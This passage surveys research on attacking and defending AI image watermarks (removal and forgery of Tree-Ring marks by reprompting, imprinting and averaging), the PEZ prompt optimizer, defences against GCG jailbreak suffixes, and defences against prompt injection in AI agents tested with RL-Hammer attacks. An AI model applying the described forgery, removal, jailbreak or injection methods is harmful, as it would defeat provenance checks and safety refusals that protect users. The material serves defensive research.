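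RingID centres and smooths the rings, moves their signal away from the corners, and places them so that taking the real part loses none of the signal. Each ring has one of two fixed values, so eleven rings give $2^{11}=2{,}048$ keys. A second pattern, made of random noise, helps against manipulations that the rings are less robust to. With all 2,048 keys, RingID identified every unaltered image and 86% of rotated ones, with little change in image quality. It still identified only 8% of images after cropping and rescaling.

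A large service would need far more keys than that. *FARI* (2026) groups RingID with the methods derived directly from Tree-Ring and treats Gaussian Shading as the start of a separate family. Gaussian Shading encodes a string of bits in the noise values themselves, rather than in their Fourier transform, so it can distinguish many more users.

### Stronger attempts at removal

The original tests covered ordinary edits. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which Wen co-authored, tested 26 attacks on Tree-Ring and two other watermarks, Stable Signature and StegaStamp. Stable Signature builds its mark into the part of the generator that produces the final pixels. StegaStamp uses a neural network trained to write marks that survive in the physical world, for example on printed pictures. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes WAVES as the first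 comprehensive benchmark of its kind.

The table shows the share of marked images detected at a 0.1% false positive rate, averaged over several strengths of each attack.

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rotation | 37.5% | 59.4% | 35.7% |
| Cropping and resizing | 33.2% | 99.5% | 54.0% |
| JPEG compression | 92.9% | 79.3% | 99.8% |
| Regeneration by another diffusion model | 61.2% | 0.1% | 94.3% |
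| Pixel changes aimed at the image encoder | 44.8% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Pixel changes aimed at an imitation detector | 49.2% | 99.9% | 100% |

StegaStamp was the most robust overall, followed by Tree-Ring. Tree-Ring's particular weakness is the encoder, the network that compresses an image before the detector works back to the noise. Small changes to the pixels can greatly alter the compressed version while the picture looks much the same. An attacker with the right encoder could reduce detection to almost zero, and companies often use public encoders, as with DALL·E 3. Without the encoder, an attacker can train an imitation detector on watermarked images from two users, then change an image's pixels until the imitation detector fails.

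An, Ding and colleagues advise companies to keep their encoders private. They also suggest more accurate ways of recovering the noise, since recovery errors weaken detection even when nobody has tampered with the image.

### Forged watermarks

Someone can also forge a watermark by putting a company's mark on an image that its model never made. Attacks using the imitation detectors in *WAVES* could erase Tree-Ring's mark but could not add it to clean images. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) presents two ways to add it. Both need only one marked image and a public diffusion model, which can differ from the company's.

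In *reprompting*, the attacker uses the public model to recover the marked image's initial noise, then generates a new picture from that noise with a different prompt. The new picture may be offensive or illegal, and it carries the company's watermark.

*Imprinting* works on existing pictures, including real photographs. Let $z$ be the compressed version of the photograph, $\mathcal{I}$ the process of working back to the initial noise, and $\tilde z_T$ the noise recovered from the marked image. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that minimizes

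$$\big\|\mathcal{I}(z+\delta)-\tilde z_T\big\|_2$$

Inverting the altered photograph then gives nearly the same noise as inverting the marked image, so a detector labels the photograph as AI-generated. Using $-\tilde z_T$ as the target instead removes the watermark from a marked image.

The attackers used Stable Diffusion 2.1. At a 1% false positive rate, Tree-Ring's detector accepted 99% of photographs imprinted with a watermark from SDXL, a larger model in the same family, and 84% of those with a watermark from PixArt-Σ. It accepted 23% for FLUX.1, which has a different architecture and encoder. Reprompting did better, succeeding 100%, 99% and 35% of the time on the same three models when the attacker could try three prompts. The removal attack reduced detection to below 15% for every model tested.

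Forged images match the key about as well as genuine ones that have gone through ordinary edits, so a threshold strict enough to reject the forgeries also rejects many genuine images. Imprinting sometimes shifts edges or spoils faces and text, but the attacker can protect these areas by pasting the original pixels back.

Tree-Ring is also vulnerable because it normally uses the same key for every image. Averaging 5,000 marked images reveals the pattern, and adding it to clean pictures made the detector identify them as watermarked at least 90% of the time, even for FLUX.1. This attack fails against Gaussian Shading, which varies the key from image to image.

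In *Semantic watermarks for AI image recognition can be easily manipulated*, an AlphaGalileo press release for a June 2025 conference talk, the researchers said that no effective defence existed. Several teams proposed defences in 2026.

*SemBind* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the watermark to what the picture shows. The company first generates a spare image from the user's prompt, and a neural network turns that image's content into a short code. The code determines which numbers in the marked noise change sign. The detector recomputes the code from the image being tested and reverses the sign changes. If the content is different, the code is too, and the detector recovers a scrambled watermark.

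Without this defence, the detector accepted 99% to 100% of forged Tree-Ring marks. With it, the detector accepted 1% to 8% of imprinted images, but still 14% to 54% of reprompted ones. Genuine marks survived ordinary edits almost as well as before. The defence requires generating two images for every one delivered, and would presumably help less if the forged image resembled the original.

*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) proposes a defence based on the damage that forgery causes. The more of the watermark an attacker transfers, the more the forged image's noise differs from a genuine image's, which limits how faithful a forgery can be.

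In *PGID*, Duong, Lei and Lau (2026) try to undo the tampering. Their method repeatedly takes the image part of the way back towards noise and then denoises it, going slightly further in the denoising direction each time, which gradually removes the attacker's changes. After a removal attack, Tree-Ring's ordinary detector found 10% to 25% of the marks without this treatment and 99% to 100% with it. With other settings, the same procedure is meant to remove forged marks. It requires no training, but the company must already suspect an image and choose the settings depending on whether it is looking for a removed mark or a forged one.

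## Finding prompts by optimization and defending against hostile ones

Image generators and language models are sensitive to the wording of prompts, and people mostly find good ones by trial and error. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, a method that searches for them automatically. Similar searches can produce prompts that make a model misbehave, and Wen soon helped to test defences against such prompts.

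### Hard and soft prompts

A *hard prompt* consists of real tokens, so people can type it into any service and reuse it with other models. A *soft prompt* is a list of embeddings that an optimizer can set to any values. These values usually don't match any token, so people can't type a soft prompt, and it doesn't work in a model with different embeddings.

Soft prompts are much easier to optimize than prompts made of tokens, because gradient descent improves a list of numbers through repeated small changes, and a token can't be changed slightly. Gradient descent can start from the embedding for "dog", but a small step away from it leads to a point that represents no word.

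Optimizing a soft prompt fully and then replacing each embedding with the nearest token usually ruins the prompt, because the nearest token can have a very different effect. If the embeddings are instead replaced after every step, the prompt may never change.

### How PEZ works

PEZ keeps a continuous prompt $P$, which can take any values, and uses it to choose the hard prompt $P'$:

1. Start with the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens as $P$.
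2. Snap each embedding in $P$ to the nearest real token, which gives $P'=\mathrm{Proj}_E(P)$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at $P'$.
4. Apply that gradient to the continuous copy, with step size $\gamma$:

$$P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}\mathcal{L}(P')$$

5. Repeat from step 2, and snap $P$ to real tokens at the end.

Suppose there are only two tokens, at 0 and 1, and the prompt starts at 0. The token at 1 would be better, and each gradient step moves the prompt 0.15 towards it. A method that rounds to the nearest token after every step moves to 0.15 and returns to 0 each time. PEZ also uses the token at 0 at first, but it keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, which moves to 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and then 0.60. The nearest token is now the one at 1, so PEZ switches to it.

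The idea comes from research on neural networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as −1 and 1. These networks train better if the optimizer keeps a precise copy of each weight and rounds it only when the network uses it.

The toy case exaggerates PEZ's advantage, since a snapping method could also escape from 0 with a larger step. In the text experiments, the researchers used step sizes of 1 to 10 for the snapping methods and 0.1 to 0.5 for PEZ. Snapping methods can work well at the right step size, but that size varies from model to model.

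PEZ can also be unstable. If the ideal point lay between the two tokens, the gradient at 0 would push the prompt up and the gradient at 1 would push it down, so PEZ could keep switching between them. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) reported large swings of this kind in practice. Users therefore need to save the best prompt found during the run.

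### Prompts for images

To find a prompt for a picture, PEZ uses CLIP, the model that links images and text. CLIP turns the prompt and the picture $x$ into embeddings $f(P)$ and $g(x)$, and PEZ maximizes their cosine similarity $\mathcal{S}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(P,x)=1-\mathcal{S}\big(f(P),g(x)\big)$$

This avoids running the image generator during the search. Wen and colleagues then gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion and used a larger CLIP model to compare the new pictures with the originals. They tested 100 images from each of four collections: LAION (images from across the web), MS COCO (everyday photographs), Celeb-A (celebrity portraits) and Lexica.art (AI-generated pictures).

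| Method | Tokens | LAION | MS COCO | Celeb-A | Lexica.art |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| AutoPrompt-SGD, which snaps every step | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

CLIP Interrogator writes a caption and adds phrases from a bank of more than 100,000 artist names and popular prompt terms. The bank contains most of the phrases in the Lexica.art prompts but few words for real faces, which helps explain why CLIP Interrogator won on Lexica.art and lost on Celeb-A. When PEZ was limited to the same bank, its Lexica.art score rose to 0.740.

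PEZ scored almost as well as CLIP Interrogator with about a tenth of the tokens, but it beat the snapping method by less than 0.01 on every collection. The soft prompts did badly even though Stable Diffusion and the CLIP model that produced them share a text encoder.

The prompts mixed informative words, such as "milkyway" and "campfire" for a night scene, with gibberish and emojis. Longer prompts always matched the target better, as measured by the CLIP model used in the search, but beyond about 16 tokens the generated pictures became less similar to the original.

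Williams and colleagues later found that PEZ's prompts produced pictures closer to the originals than those of two other optimizers, random search and GCG, and that PEZ ran faster. But an ordinary image captioner and PRISM, in which a vision-language model repeatedly revises its own prompts, gave better prompts overall. All the optimizers found prompts that scored higher on CLIP similarity than the prompts that had produced the pictures. CLIP similarity is therefore a poor guide to what an image generator will draw, and using a better optimizer would not correct this.

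By 2026, other methods scored well above PEZ. In *PromptEvolver*, Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026) asked a vision-language model for 60 prompts per picture and kept the one whose images matched the picture best. This scored 0.79 on a LAION collection, compared with 0.63 for PEZ. Their full method, which combines and edits the best prompts over several rounds, scored 0.84. The methods used different image generators, which may explain part of the gap, and the scores are not comparable with the 2023 ones.

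### Prompts for language models

PEZ can also search for words that help a language model classify text. Wen and colleagues learned prompts on GPT-2 Large and tried them on other models without further training. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, the prompts raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model nearly nine times as large, from 58.72% to 72.39%, compared with 65.28% for the best snapping method. All the methods scored about 88% on GPT-2 Large, so PEZ had an advantage only when the prompts were used on another model.

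Soft prompts still performed better than PEZ on the model they were made for. When sorting news articles into four categories, a soft prompt reached 74.92% and PEZ 70.93% with two examples per category, and 79.93% and 74.15% with four. In a separate test with much more training data, the soft prompt reached 92.76% and PEZ only 76.94%. Restricting the search to real tokens seems to reduce performance more when there is more training data.

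### The claim about safety-aligned models

The PEZ paper also showed, in its only safety test, that lists of banned words are a weak safeguard for image services. Its language-model experiments all concerned classification, and none tested whether a prompt could make a model answer a request it had learned to refuse.

Wen's dissertation abstract describes PEZ more broadly, as "revealing vulnerabilities in safety-aligned models" and as a framework for auditing both content filters and alignment. The PEZ paper supports this for simple content filters but not for alignment.

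Wen's later work also casts doubt on the broader claim. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, cited PEZ as an efficient text optimizer and wrote that such optimizers had "not been strong enough to attack generative models". Williams and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GCG could overcome language models' refusals but PEZ could not. They could not explain why PEZ did better than GCG for images.

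### Filtering, paraphrasing and retraining

GCG adds an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request, so that the model answers instead of refusing. Jain and colleagues tested whether simple defences could stop it.

The optimized strings usually look like gibberish, so a language model finds them very improbable. *Perplexity* measures this for a text $X$ of $|X|$ tokens:

$$\log \mathrm{ppl}(X)=-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i=1}^{|X|}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

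The filter flags a prompt if its perplexity is above a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold just high enough to let through a collection of harmful requests in plain English, which the model should refuse by itself. Against five models, the filter caught at least 99% of the optimized prompts. But it also flagged 6.3% of harmless requests on average, or 8.9% when it checked ten tokens at a time. The researchers thought this was too many to reject outright, and suggested passing flagged prompts to another defence.

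An attacker who knows about the filter can search for more natural strings. The optimizers of the time struggled to find strings that were both natural and effective, and a single attack already took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier. Jain and colleagues warned that better optimizers might change this.

The filter has little effect on attacks in readable language. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences, tested it on Llama-3-8B against nine types of attack, using a different threshold. The filter stopped 38% of GCG prompts but none from the other eight types. The attacks' average success rate was 23.9% with the filter and 23.7% without any defence. However, the filter added almost no delay and raised the fewest false alarms of the defences tested.

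To remove the optimized string, Jain and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt before it reached the target model. On the model Vicuna, the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without the string. On Guanaco it fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without the string. Paraphrasing helped less on Alpaca, where the rate fell only from 96% to 88%, because that model rarely refused harmful requests and answered 95% of them even without the string.

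Paraphrasing lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests by 10% to 15%. Sometimes ChatGPT answered a question instead of rephrasing it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information.

A milder defence splits tokens into smaller pieces, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing", to disrupt attack strings that depend on particular tokens. It reduced the attack's success to 52% on both Vicuna and Guanaco, but did not help on Falcon. It also made Vicuna slightly more likely to answer harmful requests that had no attack string.

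Retraining the model was the least effective defense. Ideally, a model would learn from newly optimized attacks throughout its training, but GCG can take hours to produce one, so the researchers instead used harmful prompts written by people, paired with refusals. Optimized attacks succeeded 96% of the time before this retraining and 95% to 96% of the time after it. When the researchers also trained the model away from harmful answers, it repeated the same token in response to almost every prompt.

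### Testing defences against prompt injection

Prompt injections are instructions hidden in what an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. Wen's 2025 study, RL-Hammer, found that leading AI agents remained vulnerable to them despite having defences. Other researchers have since used its automated attacks to test new defences.

In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent on its own mistakes. They insert hostile instructions into records of ordinary tasks and collect the agent's responses, including those that obey the instructions. A stronger model then explains why the correct action is better, and the agent learns to produce both the explanation and the action.

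In *Heads of Security* (2026), Shilov, Yang and colleagues change the model's attention instead. Jonas Geiping, Wen's frequent co-author at Maryland, is one of the paper's two senior authors. The method labels each token as trusted or untrusted and learns how much each part of the attention mechanism should draw on untrusted text. The model can still use a web page's contents but is less likely to follow instructions in it. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the method trains only 46,080 numbers.

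Both teams compared their methods with SecAlign, which trains models to prefer responses that ignore instructions in outside material. Two of Wen's co-authors on RL-Hammer helped develop SecAlign. The table shows how often RL-Hammer's attacks succeeded.

| Model | New defence | Undefended | With SecAlign | With new defence |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-Reflection | 98.5% | 69.5% | 17.5% |
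| Qwen3-8B | Self-Reflection | 59.5% | not tested | 17.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Heads of Security | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Heads of Security | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues report attack success rates at the end of each test, averaged over two runs on 100 cases. At its worst point, their defence let through 26.5% of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Shilov and colleagues report the highest success rate of any attacker they tried, which was 36% against GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model.

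Tests with fixed attacks gave very different results. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded 0.95% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B with SecAlign and 1.26% with Self-Reflection, so SecAlign looked slightly safer. In the Heads of Security study, a standard set of fixed attacks never succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B even without a defence, while RL-Hammer succeeded 97% of the time. These results support Wen's argument that weak tests make models look safer than they are.

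The new defences also made some models worse at completing tasks. When there was no attack, Self-Reflection lowered Qwen3-8B's completion rate on AgentDojo from 60.8% to 51.6%, although Llama-3.1-8B improved. Heads of Security barely changed most scores, but Llama-3.3-70B's completion rate on one set of agent tasks fell from 33.7% to 18.3%.

The low success rates against Heads of Security may partly reflect weak attackers. The most successful attacks against it were ones the researchers had developed against SecAlign, probably because attackers facing Heads of Security succeeded too rarely to learn much. A different attack, with full access to the model, still succeeded in half of cases, though it needed about three times as much computation as it did against the undefended model. Shilov and colleagues say that no finite set of tests can prove a defence secure. Their method also depends on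 someone labelling the sources correctly, and it does not suit tasks such as installing software, in which the agent should follow outside instructions.
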